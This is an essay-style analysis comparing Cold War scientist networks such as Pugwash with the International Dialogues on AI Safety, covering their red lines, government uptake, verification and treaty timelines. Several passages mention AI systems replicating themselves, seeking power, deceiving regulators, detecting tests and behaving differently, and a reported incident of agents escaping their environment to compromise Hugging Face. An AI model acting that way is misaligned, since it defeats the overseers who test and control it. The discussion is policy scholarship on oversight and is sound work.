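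The available Soviet files often contain more evidence of how the state managed its scientists than of how the scientists affected policy. In January 1960 Rotblat wrote to Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, suggesting a meeting in Geneva to help resolve technical disputes in the test ban talks. Three weeks later the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and Yevgeny Fedorov, the chief Soviet scientist at the 1958 talks, asked the Communist Party's Central Committee to send a delegation. The party Secretariat considered the request on 23 February. These documents, cited by Evangelista (1995) in *The paradox of state strength*, show who wanted to attend and who had to approve it, but not that any leader thought differently afterwards.

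Even with more complete records, historians might not be able to separate Pugwash's influence from that of official diplomacy. Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya Antimissile defense*, recalls from his time as a Soviet diplomat that American proposals to give up missile defences reached Moscow by several routes from early 1964. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, a deputy foreign minister and some of the scientists in Pugwash all heard them. A superior then assigned Timerbaev to collect them all. An official who read the collection might not have known which message had persuaded him.

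Some Americans could have learned the main arguments for arms control at home, without attending international meetings such as Pugwash. In his lecture *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, Evangelista (2023) names several people who took part in an arms control seminar run by Harvard and MIT in about 1960. They included Kissinger, Paul Doty and Jerome Wiesner, as well as McGeorge Bundy and Walt Rostow, who both later served as national security adviser.

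Participants' memories fill some of the gaps but do not always agree. Rotblat credited the physicists Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov with shaping Soviet policy on missile defence. The interviewer in Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* points out that Andrei Sakharov, a Soviet physicist with similar views, gave no sign in his memoirs that he knew of such allies. Both accounts could be accurate, since Soviet scientists may not have known what their colleagues told officials in private. But Rotblat ran Pugwash for many years and was its main historian until the 1990s. Its early leaders had also written an official history that reduced Cyrus Eaton's role to money and logistics.

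Looking only at famous successes can also exaggerate the scientists' influence. Millionshchikov's 1972 draft report traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and a ban on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed. To judge that claim, a historian would also need to know how many proposals governments ignored. Suppose scientists make 200 recommendations and governments would have adopted 5% of them anyway. Ten would become policy even if nobody in government had read them, and supporters could later credit the scientists with all ten.

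Historians are cautious about how much Pugwash influenced arms control. Kraft and colleagues separate direct influence on state policy from indirect influence on the climate of opinion around it. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may also have had direct influence. As evidence that it mattered, they mention greetings from heads of state, tributes from Kissinger and Gorbachev, and the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, which Pugwash shared with Rotblat. These show that politicians and the Nobel committee respected Pugwash, but not that leaders acted on its advice. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in *Pugwash in the 21st Century*, describe its impact on world politics as modest.

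Rubinson's review is more favourable, judging by the passages Karnofsky quotes. Rubinson suggests that Pugwash may have had its greatest influence on Soviet policy in the 1980s. Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons, and Rubinson names two of his advisers, Georgy Arbatov and the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. Gorbachev's statement is better evidence than a scientist's memoir because he made the decisions himself. However, he was speaking to the head of the organisation he was praising, and Rubinson also credits the wider movement against nuclear weapons.

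### Chen's study of the whole network

Another approach compares all contacts between scientists with all agreements between states, instead of choosing famous cases. Chen, in *Transnational Scientific Communities Facilitate Cooperation in the International Nuclear Regime*, gathered records of about 5,000 scientists who attended Pugwash meetings and of the nuclear treaties that states joined. The data cover 1957 to 2007, in five periods.

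This network links scientists who took part in Pugwash together, states that share a nuclear agreement, and each scientist to a home state. Chen looked for cases where two states share an agreement and a scientist from one took part in Pugwash with a scientist from the other. An exponential random graph model estimates whether this pattern occurs more often than expected from the network's other features.

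An invented example has ten countries, which form 45 pairs. Fifteen pairs share a treaty, and scientists from the two countries have met in 12 of them (80%). Scientists have met in only nine of the other 30 pairs (30%). Treaties and scientific meetings clearly go together in this example, but geography might be the reason, because neighbouring countries may sign more treaties and hold more joint meetings. Chen's model therefore controls for region, trade, possession of nuclear weapons, the similarity of two states' treaty commitments, and the tendency of states with shared partners to form ties with each other. After these adjustments, scientific contact and treaty ties were still aligned in four of the five periods.

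The study is evidence that the link between meetings and treaties extends beyond a few celebrated cases, but it cannot show that the meetings caused any of the treaties. Better political relations could produce both, since leaders who want an agreement may also let their scientists travel. In Chen's account, influence runs both ways, with scientists providing information that helps governments cooperate and governments limiting what scientists may do.

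The periods are also long. One runs from 1965 to 1984, so the model could match a meeting in 1983 with a treaty signed in 1968. The model counts shared agreements rather than their contents, so it cannot show whether a scientist suggested any of the articles in them.

### Open and closed governments

Chen also tested whether the alignment depended on a state's political system. In 1985–1990 and 1991–1999, states with open systems accounted for the alignment. Chen argues that this is because scientists in these countries can reach officials more easily and pass on what they have learned.

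Evangelista's work on the Soviet Union suggests a different advantage for closed states. Outsiders had trouble reaching Soviet leaders, but the few scientists with access could influence policy quickly because so few people made the decisions. American scientists had to compete with many other groups for attention. In 1999 Evangelista described how Khrushchev overruled his foreign ministry, which preferred openly pro-Communist peace organisations to Pugwash. Khrushchev had met and corresponded with the physicist Leo Szilard, who convinced him that the Pugwash meetings were worthwhile.

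Nuclear testing provides a later example. In 1963 the Soviet Union refused to accept more than three automatic seismic stations. But in October 1985 Velikhov told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that it would let a foreign group place seismometers around its main test site in Kazakhstan. Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, was already promoting a similar project. He describes the news as an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy. The two sides met in Moscow in May 1986 to plan the work, and American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan by July.

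How quickly the scientists' proposals became policy depended on having a leader who was willing to listen. Scientists proposed limits on missile defence in 1964, but Kosygin was still rejecting them in 1967. After 1989, political reform gave Soviet campaigners more freedom to promote their policies, but Evangelista finds that they had less success getting them carried out. No single supporter at the top could put their ideas into effect any longer.

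The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. Chen's model covers many pairs of states, so the American–Soviet pair counts for little in it, however important those two countries were to arms control. Evangelista examines how one powerful state made a few decisions. An open political system does not guarantee scientists access to officials. Rotblat and Bertrand Russell could criticise British nuclear policy freely, but officials distrusted them and treated them as outsiders.

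### Propaganda, intelligence and controlled delegations

Governments also used Pugwash for their own purposes. The Soviet press presented it as a worldwide association whose views matched the Communist Party's programme, according to Fabian Lüscher's chapter in *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020). The Chinese government saw the conferences as a chance to improve China's international image. It vetted the physicist Zhou Peiyuan and briefed him before meetings. It stopped sending anyone after 1960, and Chinese scientists did not return until 1985.

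Intelligence services also took an interest in Pugwash. The party leadership approved all four members of the Soviet delegation to the first conference in 1957. One of them, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but Lüscher writes that he was also monitoring the meeting for the KGB. Western governments may have done something similar, since the historian John Krige has argued that intelligence gathering played a part in scientific exchanges under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme.

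American officials had less control over their scientists, but they still applied pressure. In the early 1960s the State Department barred members of the arms control agency's advisory board from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash, as Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) note in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. In 1964 Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, declined a request for Johnson to send greetings to the Karlovy Vary conference, although Kennedy had sent them to earlier meetings. The next year the physicist Bernard Feld admitted that he had taken a more "establishment" line than usual at the Venice conference because he felt people in Washington were treating it as a test.

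This control makes influence harder to trace. When a Soviet delegate accepted an American idea, he might have been persuaded or might have had permission to explore a concession his government was already considering. Either could be true of the three Soviet scientists who signed the black box proposal in 1962. If they had such permission, their government was using them to test American opinion, and the influence ran in the opposite direction to the one Pugwash's supporters describe.

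But supervision could also help a message reach officials. Those who questioned delegates after a conference would hear what the other side had said, and a delegate they trusted could pass on more than an independent critic could. Pavlichenko was still involved nearly thirty years after the first conference. In September 1986, according to a letter to Meselson from Pugwash's Geneva office, he was back in Geneva for official negotiations and called to ask about Meselson's planned trip to Moscow. He stressed that he had helped arrange it through a channel of his own.

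## How far AI scientists' red lines have reached governments

Chinese and Western AI scientists have met five times since 2023 in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Some of them see the Cold War as a precedent. In 2024 the signatories of a statement in Beijing wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had once "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted the next meeting, compares the dialogues with Pugwash, which he describes as influential in achieving the treaties on test bans, missile defence, non-proliferation, and biological and chemical weapons, though the historical evidence supports only part of that list.

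Four computer scientists convened the first meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) near Oxford on 31 October 2023, the day before Britain opened its AI Safety Summit. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to IDAIS, its organiser, the Safe AI Forum, takes no money from AI companies, but company staff do take part. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI among the Beijing signatories, and a researcher at the American developer Anthropic among those in Venice and Shanghai. Two staff members of CAICT, a state-affiliated Chinese institute that advises on policy, also signed in Shanghai. Pugwash had a similar mixture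 of independent scientists and people close to power, but it moved away from public declarations in the early 1960s, whereas the AI scientists publish a signed statement after every meeting.

### Five red lines and three later statements

The Beijing signatories proposed five limits in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- *Autonomous replication or improvement:* no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.
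- *Power seeking:* no system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- *Help with weapons:* no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- *Cyberattacks:* no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- *Deception:* no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

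Treaty drafters would have to define "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", and decide what counts as human assistance. Under a literal reading of the first red line, a company would cross it if its staff approved each improvement an AI system made to itself but did none of the work.

To enforce the limits, the scientists also proposed that governments register large AI models and training runs, and that developers be required to show their systems would not cross a red line. Countries would need to meet common standards, checked by an international audit, to get access to global markets.

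IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from that September's meeting in Venice, tried to make the red lines more practical by proposing early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a system might be close to a red line. A developer whose system passed a threshold would have to submit a safety case, a detailed argument that the design is safe, which independent experts might have to approve. The 2026 meeting took place in London from 17 to 19 April. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), an article from the institute Zhang founded, includes the full statement in English.

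| Meeting | Main additions |
|---|---|
| Venice, September 2024 | Early-warning thresholds, safety cases, emergency plans, and research on ways for states to check one another's claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | A warning that some existing systems can and do undermine human control; verifiable red lines for AI behaviour; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Testing and delayed release of systems with dangerous cyber abilities, under a legal compact; compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA |

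The London signatories did not use the term "red line". They focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals, terrorists and lone individuals, and mentioned loss of control mainly as a later risk. The United States and China share these adversaries, and may find it easier to negotiate about them than about limits on their own most advanced systems.

### Tracing help with weapons of mass destruction

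In a statement from their first meeting, published in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, the scientists warned that AI systems might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. The American government had already adopted a similar position. On 30 October 2023, the day before the meeting, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on certain powerful models. The order defined these models partly by whether they could make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

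China had also acted first, though in more general terms. In its Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), published on 20 October, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on countries to prevent terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI. The dialogues therefore cannot have created either position. Individual scientists may still have contributed, since Bengio and Russell had testified to a US Senate subcommittee that July.

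Two other official texts are close to the red line. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its preamble gives help with such weapons as an example. The Act is binding but does not ban the capability outright. EU governments had approved its wording a month before the Beijing meeting. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that AI could pose severe risks if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The statement is not binding, and China did not join it. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI and later signed the Shanghai statement, urged governments at the Seoul summit to agree on red lines. His appeal makes a link to the scientists plausible but does not show that they influenced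 the ministers' wording.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the revival of American interest in talks with China to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. In May, after Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out how to keep such models away from non-state actors. The London scientists had made a similar recommendation in April. They may have reinforced the idea, but Anthropic's announcement is enough to explain both their recommendation and Bessent's statement.

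The proposal has not gone beyond the second of the five stages, government position. Treaties already bar states from developing biological or chemical weapons, with or without AI, but neither convention limits what a general-purpose AI system may be able to do. An unofficial US–China group is working on part of this gap. The *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* (2026), from an American non-profit and a Chinese arms control association, calls for joint assessments of biological risks, including those involving AI, but does not propose a treaty.

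### Tracing autonomous replication

The preamble to the EU's AI Act also lists the risk of models copying themselves or training other models, again in wording that governments had approved before the Beijing meeting. The Seoul ministers came closer to the scientists' language when they described "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval as a possible severe risk. But METR, a research group that tests AI systems, was already using that phrase in 2023, so the ministers may not have taken it from the Beijing meeting.

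The strongest evidence of the dialogues' influence comes from China. The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the Beijing meeting, and the organisers reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Six months later, a Chinese government standards committee published its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI systems that replicate themselves and seek external power among future risks. These correspond to two of the five red lines. The timing and wording are consistent with influence, but the only account of the officials' reaction comes from the organisers, and Chinese scientists had other ways to make the same argument. Zeng Yi, who signed the first three statements, had told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction. Zheng Nanning,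 a computer scientist who is not on the dialogues' signatory lists, briefed the Communist Party's Politburo in April 2025. That July he warned publicly that AI that runs its own training could exceed human control.

At about the same time, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for developers. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, uncontrolled AI research, and biological and chemical risks, among others. The laboratory tested 18 large models against them. Here the connection is documented, because Tse and researchers from the laboratory signed the Shanghai statement that week. But the ideas may not have started with the dialogues, since the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had suggested "yellow" warning lines and red lines in July 2024, two months before the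 scientists in Venice proposed early-warning thresholds. The framework is voluntary guidance from a research institution, not state policy.

Xi has since adopted the broader concern. In a July 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency response systems. This is a government position on human control, but not a proposal to ban autonomous replication. Neither this position nor the red line on weapons has led to a mandate for negotiations.

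### Other routes to governments

Private meetings give some scientists unusually direct access to senior officials. During his 2025 visit to Shanghai, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed the Beijing statement, met Politburo member Chen Jining and a vice minister of science and technology. Concordia AI notes that the official accounts do not reveal which AI risks they discussed.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, works through public pressure. Its signatories asked governments to agree on clear, verifiable limits by the end of 2026. *Global call for AI red lines* describes several possible limits, including bans on autonomous replication and bioweapon design, but the signatories did not choose among them. The Future Society, one of the groups behind the call, later asked experts for more specific proposals. They suggested seven areas for red lines, including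 loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, though not all participants agreed on the details, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026).

The International AI Safety Report presents evidence and makes no proposals. Bengio chairs it, and the other three founders of the dialogues have also worked on it. More than 30 countries backed the February 2026 edition. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Fattahi (2026) summarises the report's finding that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse. Governments may use the report to set thresholds, but no treaty requires them to respond to it, whereas the Montreal Protocol requires its parties to respond to its ozone assessments.

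In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created another channel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence for all member states. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that such panels can make safety discussions less political, but warns that politicians may reframe expert advice to suit their aims.

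### Official initiatives in late 2026

The most important official talks are between the United States and China, and supporters of the talks disagree about their purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation as part of a system for managing crises. MacCarthy and Schonander think even that is too ambitious. They want technical experts to compare testing methods and safeguards, without either side making its actions conditional on concessions from the other. They also warn against repeating a 2024 meeting in Geneva, where American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials and the discussion drifted into trade and politics.

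So far, the talks are closer to the modest version. In September Trump and Xi agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). As of mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

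Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Trump said at Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). An agreement between leaders can influence policy without becoming a treaty. In 2024 Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but neither made a formal commitment to the other.

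Three other initiatives have broader aims but little legal force. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, and that neither the United States nor China signed.

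On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Either initiative could eventually lead to treaty talks, but neither gives diplomats a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

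As of 5 December 2026, no government or international body is known to have a mandate to negotiate a treaty on either of the two red lines. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and includes neither red line. Diplomats have come closer to a mandate on autonomous weapons, which were not among the Beijing scientists' five red lines. In 2023 the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons told an expert group to develop elements of an international instrument for these weapons, but did not decide whether it would be binding.

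## Where the AI case differs from the precedents

Scientists proposed the AI red lines in Beijing less than three years ago, and governments have taken longer than that to start talks before. American scientists urged limits on missile defences in January 1964, and official talks opened in November 1969. The lack of a negotiating mandate is therefore only weak evidence that the red lines have failed. However, AI differs from the earlier cases in ways that could make a treaty harder to reach.

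### Do AI scientists agree about the danger?

Members of an epistemic community, as Haas defines it, share beliefs about what causes a problem. An epistemic community supporting the red line on autonomous replication would have to agree that an AI system could escape human control, and roughly how. AI researchers as a whole do not agree on this.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. In one version of its main question, 1,321 of them gave the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objected in Scientific American's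 *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already expected disaster.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey that asked researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI, not to estimate probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 10% for misuse. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud that is already happening, so the two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Both are also old for such a fast-moving field.

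Later surveys found more concern but little more agreement. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts who rated "dangerous capabilities", a category that includes deception, weapons development and self-proliferation, saw on average a 21.5% chance of catastrophe within five years if nobody added safeguards. But the survey counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and experts rated only risks in their own field. When the whole panel listed their three main concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

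More than half of AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026). That is agreement about policy, which members of an interest group can also reach for different reasons. Agreement about causes is harder to find. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), about 40% of the root disagreements about existential risk concern causal models, meaning beliefs about how one event would lead to another. Forecasts account for 26% and facts for 19%.

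The best-known researchers disagree especially sharply. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution, so machines will not have it unless people build it in. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and they would rather make society more resilient than restrict who can have powerful models. By contrast, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers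 reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

*Why do Experts Disagree* also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it.

The latest International AI Safety Report finds that abilities which could undermine human control have improved in tests, but that the evidence is still insufficient to determine whether today's systems will develop into ones that escape control. According to the report, it is also hard to say at what level of ability governments should make safeguards compulsory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes loss-of-control assessment in its research agenda, but scientists can agree that the risk needs study and still disagree about the answer.

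Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole, but measurements had already shown that CFCs were accumulating and that chlorine could destroy ozone. AI researchers have experiments and a few incidents. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in one incident, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A sceptic can accept all of this and still regard the incident as an ordinary security failure.

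The disagreement in these surveys may be less of a problem for Haas's theory than it appears, because his definition applies to a network, not a whole profession. The signatories of the Beijing statement could count as an epistemic community even if most of their colleagues disagree. The red line on weapons also needs less agreement, since people can worry about terrorists using AI without believing that it will escape control. Weapons and cyberattacks were the panel's most common concern. But in the test ban talks, a respected minority of scientists gave reluctant officials a technical reason to refuse a wider treaty, and LeCun and others could do the same for AI.

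### Experts inside the companies

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland could work out what CFCs do in the stratosphere without DuPont's permission. The chemicals were in the air, where any laboratory with the right instruments could measure them. But outside scientists can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them, and the leading companies have stronger models than those they sell.

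The companies also employ many of the people best able to judge the risks. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Brandt and Segal surveyed 350 foreign policy specialists for *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, and almost 70% thought the leading AI developers would be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. Many feared that the developers would capture the governments meant to oversee them.

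Some outside evaluators now have better access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, would have access similar to its own staff's. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. By comparison, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors a legal right to enter factories.

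A dispute in October 2026 showed how sensitive these contacts can be. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three rejected that account and accused the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, but on either one the employer decided what its experts could tell an outside evaluator. The three feared that colleagues would be slower to disagree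 openly.

Control by an employer is not new. The Communist Party approved Soviet delegates to Pugwash, and the State Department barred some American advisers from bilateral contacts. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants in AI dialogues to have closer ties to their government than American participants do, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash. But American AI scientists now work mainly for companies, so persuading them does not bring a proposal any closer to the officials who negotiate treaties.

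Ozone research also provides a more hopeful precedent. Mack McFarland worked for DuPont while serving on the Ozone Trends Panel, whose findings led the company to give up CFCs. There is some evidence that AI researchers in industry think much like their academic colleagues. Karanam notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of each group in the 2024 survey worried most about existential risk. Outsiders can also study models that developers publish for anyone to download, including most Chinese ones, though these are some months behind the best American models.

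Secrecy affects the dialogues themselves. Guest and colleagues warn that scientists who discuss safety in detail may reveal how to build more powerful systems, and that their employers may stop them from attending for that reason. They recommend focusing on conceptual questions and leaving out technical specifics. This is sensible, but it can make the dialogues less useful to negotiators. Pugwash's work on chemical weapons helped negotiators because it went into detail about particular plants and chemicals.

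### What inspectors could measure

An underground nuclear explosion sends seismic waves across borders whether or not the government responsible cooperates. A training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, emits no comparable signal. But a large run needs a building full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so most verification proposals start with the chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes using physical inspections and continuous monitoring to confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre. Inspectors could then ignore sites too small for a large training run. Suppose two countries ban training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's since-revoked order. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

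| Site | Operations per second | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 29 days |
| 10,000 chips | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 289 days |
| Ten linked sites with 10,000 chips each | Up to 4 × 10¹⁹ | 29 days or more |

Inspectors might reasonably exempt the site with 10,000 chips, since a breach there would take most of a year. But a government could use distributed training to spread a run across ten such sites and finish nearly as fast as one with a single large centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats progress in distributed training as the main problem with such exemptions.

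Chip counts also measure the resources that go into a model, not what it can do. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. The 1972 limits on missile launchers had a similar gap, because both countries could put more warheads on each missile.

Data centres also serve hospitals, banks and ordinary customers, so closing them all would be very expensive. Inspectors would have to distinguish a prohibited training run from permitted work on the same chips, much as chemical weapons inspectors have to tell whether a pesticide plant is making nerve agents. Close inspection could also reveal how a company trains its models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

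The Beijing red lines limit what AI systems can do, so counting chips would not be enough to verify compliance. Testers would have to check whether a model could help make a weapon or copy itself to another computer. Models can often detect when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use. If a test does not reveal a dangerous ability, the testers may just not have found the right prompt. Seismologists had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, but a bomb could not change its signal in response to being monitored.

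| What inspectors check | What they could learn | Main weakness | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The largest training run a site could carry out | Several small sites can work together | Counting missile silos |
| Records of how chips are used | Whether a large training run took place | Records can be false or reveal trade secrets | Tracking phosphorus through a chemical plant |
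| Test results | Whether a model showed a prohibited ability | Testers may miss the ability | None of the earlier treaties |

In some respects AI is easier to check than germ weapons. Advanced chips do not multiply as bacteria do, and only a few companies can make them. Verification methods may also improve faster than today's experts expect, as methods for detecting underground nuclear tests did in the 1960s. But that progress depended on a large increase in government funding, and the comprehensive test ban treaty still took until 1996.

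### Treaties take years and AI changes in months

The earlier proposals took between two and 37 years to become treaty text.

| Proposal | First made | Treaty text | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat toxins as biological weapons | 1970 | 1972 | 2 |
| Ban some nuclear tests but not underground ones | 1959 | 1963 | 4 |
| Ban biological weapons separately | 1966 | 1972 | 6 |
| Limit missile defences | 1964 | 1972 | 8 |
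| Limit CFCs | 1974 | 1987 | 13 |
| Inspect chemical plants | 1974 | 1993 | 19 |
| Monitor tests with automatic seismic stations | 1959 | 1996 | 37 |

METR measures AI progress, mainly on software work, by the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. The best public models went from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. Limiting missile defences took eight years. Nobody can safely project the trend that far, but even a few more years of it would leave negotiators with very different systems from those they started with.

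A rule that fixed an amount of computing power could therefore be out of date before it took effect. The Montreal Protocol's parties avoided this problem by reviewing their limits at least every four years, but by METR's estimate there would be about 13 doublings in that time. An AI treaty would need reviews every few months, or a permanent body that could change the thresholds itself.

Rapid progress also affects whether countries would keep to an agreement. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one that is six months behind. At the start, a follower that secretly carried on would need 12 months rather than six to catch up with the halted leader, because it had been getting 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries and would have less to copy as the gap closed.

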